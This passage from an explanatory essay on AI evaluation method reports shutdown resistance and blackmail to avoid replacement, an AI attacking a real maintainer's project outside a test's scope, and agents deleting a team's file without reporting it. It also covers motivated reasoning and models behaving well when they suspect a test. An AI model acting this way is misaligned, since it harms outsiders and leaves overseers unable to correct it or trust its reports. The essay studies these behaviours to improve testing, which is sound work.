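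Testers need to try several paraphrases of an instruction, because two prompts with nearly the same meaning can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's strongest prompt told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions stopped all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well.

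Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because post-training teaches models to give system prompts special weight.

Palisade also attributes the resistance to the unfinished task, so the two groups now largely agree on why the models resisted. But the thirteen models differed substantially in how much they resisted, which the prompt alone can't explain. Even when clear instructions remove a behaviour, the weights may still have contributed to it.

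Neither group compared a model before and after a particular round of training. One reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post suggested replacing the maths task with a goal trained in by fine-tuning, and one of the researchers replied that he would expect stronger resistance. Running the model on the same prompts before and after that fine-tuning would complete the four-way comparison.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

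During a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack an unrelated software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it described the project's maintainer, a real person, as a simulated part of the exercise.

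The context may have misled the model. Such exercises often contain simulated people, so a model might mistake a real person for a simulated one and attack them. If so, correcting the facts in the context should stop the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident. They started from a compaction summary made just before a key step of the attack. In that summary, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The model then continued the task, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. In other runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer.

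With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing is probably above 88%. The facts changed its answers but had no visible effect on whether it continued the attack.

An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that such a limit would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary.

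Asking a model directly about harm is itself a prompt. It puts the possibility of harm into the context, which a long technical task may never do, so the model's answer may not show that it knew it was doing harm during the task. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

The wording of the question mattered too. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

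Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for saying the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly keep such files. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the details of that training.

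### The same scenarios with other models

Järviniemi and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and changed the model. They wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main kind of reason found in each model's reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
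|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

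The two models at 0% may be very different. Opus 5.5 mostly did not attack because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. An easier target might therefore raise GPT-5.5's rate more than Opus 5.5's. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

Of the models compared here, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come closest to being one model before and after a change, and the rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between them. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour out, or training may have taught the newer models to behave well mainly in situations that look like tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. If they behave well mainly when they suspect a test, that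 would be a changed response to one kind of context, as in the 2% and 80% example. Testers can't distinguish that from a general improvement using the same scenarios. They would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may instead overstate what it would do on real systems, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

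Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison from December 2026, also keeps the scenarios fixed and varies the model. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

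Since the models faced the same scenarios, a gap of 62 points is good evidence that they differ, but it doesn't show which part of their training caused the difference. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but the two Gemini models may differ in much more than their training against cheating. The rates also don't show how each model would respond to a clear instruction not to cheat. If a model cheats in 50% of runs, it matters whether that instruction would reduce the rate to zero or leave it unchanged, because those are different problems.

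*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, because narrow bad habits sometimes spread in training. But trained behaviours can also depend on the prompt's format or subject, so a low rate of cheating in 25 scenarios is limited reassurance about a very different scenario.

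### Claims that a chatbot has acquired a lasting self

Some users believe that, over weeks of conversation, their chatbot has developed a self with its own name, memories and attachment to them. The same kind of comparison can test where such a character is stored.

If the conversations had changed the model's weights, the character should also appear to strangers using the same model. If the character depends on the text of the conversation, it should disappear in a fresh session with memory features off, and another copy of the model should be able to resume it from the transcript. What is known about how chatbots run favours the second explanation. For example, the agent called Paul came back whenever his description was supplied again.

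A fair test has to avoid suggesting the answer. Opening a new session with "Do you remember me?" invites the model to play someone who does, so a warm or mysterious reply proves little. The user could instead agree on a randomly chosen word with the chatbot, start a new session with memory off, and ask for the word. If the word was drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

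The character can also seem to return on its own when the user opens each session with the same pet name, tone and questions, which cue the same role again. A session that a stranger opens with a neutral question is a better comparison.

People who have never met may get very similar characters from the same model. That is evidence of a tendency in the weights, like the drift towards gratitude and symbols when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, but not that any one user's conversations changed the model. If a company later trains on its users' chats, the result would be a new version of the model that everyone shares.

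The character's continuity is still real, but it lasts only as long as the text does. Saved notes can keep a character going for months, and a user could even paste them into another company's chatbot. These tests also can't show whether a model has experiences, which is a separate question from where its character is stored.

### What a prompted behaviour is evidence of

Summerfield and colleagues object that experiments in which the prompt asks for bad behaviour reveal little beyond models' tendency to follow instructions. Bayes' rule shows when this objection is strong. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model only follows instructions, and a second is that it also has some tendency of its own to mislead people. If the prompt asks for wrong answers, the chance of getting one might be 95% under both hypotheses, so a wrong answer doesn't help distinguish them. If the prompt forbids wrong answers,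 the chance might be 1% under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second, so a single wrong answer would multiply the odds of the second relative to the first by 20.

The shutdown experiments fall between these cases, because the model had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown. The attacks in the Mythos 5 replays are harder to explain as obedience. The task called for results but included no instruction to target outsiders, and in three runs the attack violated an explicit prohibition.

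The opposing position is that every prompted behaviour is also a fact about the weights, since the weights determine how the model responds to each context. What matters in practice is how often people and software produce that context:

rate in use = Σ P(context) × P(behaviour | context)

Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations, and never otherwise. That is four cases per million conversations, so a hundred ordinary test runs would almost certainly include none. It would be reasonable to call the behaviour an artefact of the prompt if only a researcher would ever write such a prompt, but not if ordinary use sometimes produces one.

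Much published testing deliberately searches for such contexts. For example, Anthropic describes its summer 2026 simulations of several companies' models as an active search for misaligned behaviour. Such a search can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the rates it finds don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that it makes little difference whether a model has a lasting wish to survive. Being switched off makes almost any task harder to finish, so a capable model could work this out again in every conversation and resist. On this view, an instruction that stops the resistance in one environment shows only that the model currently gives instructions more weight than this reasoning. The instruction wouldn't prevent the many other harmful shortcuts that no one thought to forbid.

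One of the researchers replied that the difference matters a great deal, because if a model takes its goals from the context, developers can add a limit that overrides them. He compared such a model to a powerful and dangerous tool, and a model whose own goal persists across contexts to a dangerous agent. He expected limits written in plain language to work better as models improved.

The Mythos 5 replays partly test that expectation. A written limit prevented most of the attacks that 16 relevant facts had failed to prevent, which supports the researcher, but it still failed in three of 25 runs, too often for a developer to rely on it. Another reader cited Anthropic's 2025 simulations, in which most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement even though they had no assigned goal and the new model would have the same aims. Conflicting instructions can't easily explain that, although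 Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

In any simulated test, a model may misbehave because it has correctly worked out that nobody will be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the misbehaviour as important evidence anyway. In the July incident, the model said its target was simulated, but the target was real. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real, OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation.
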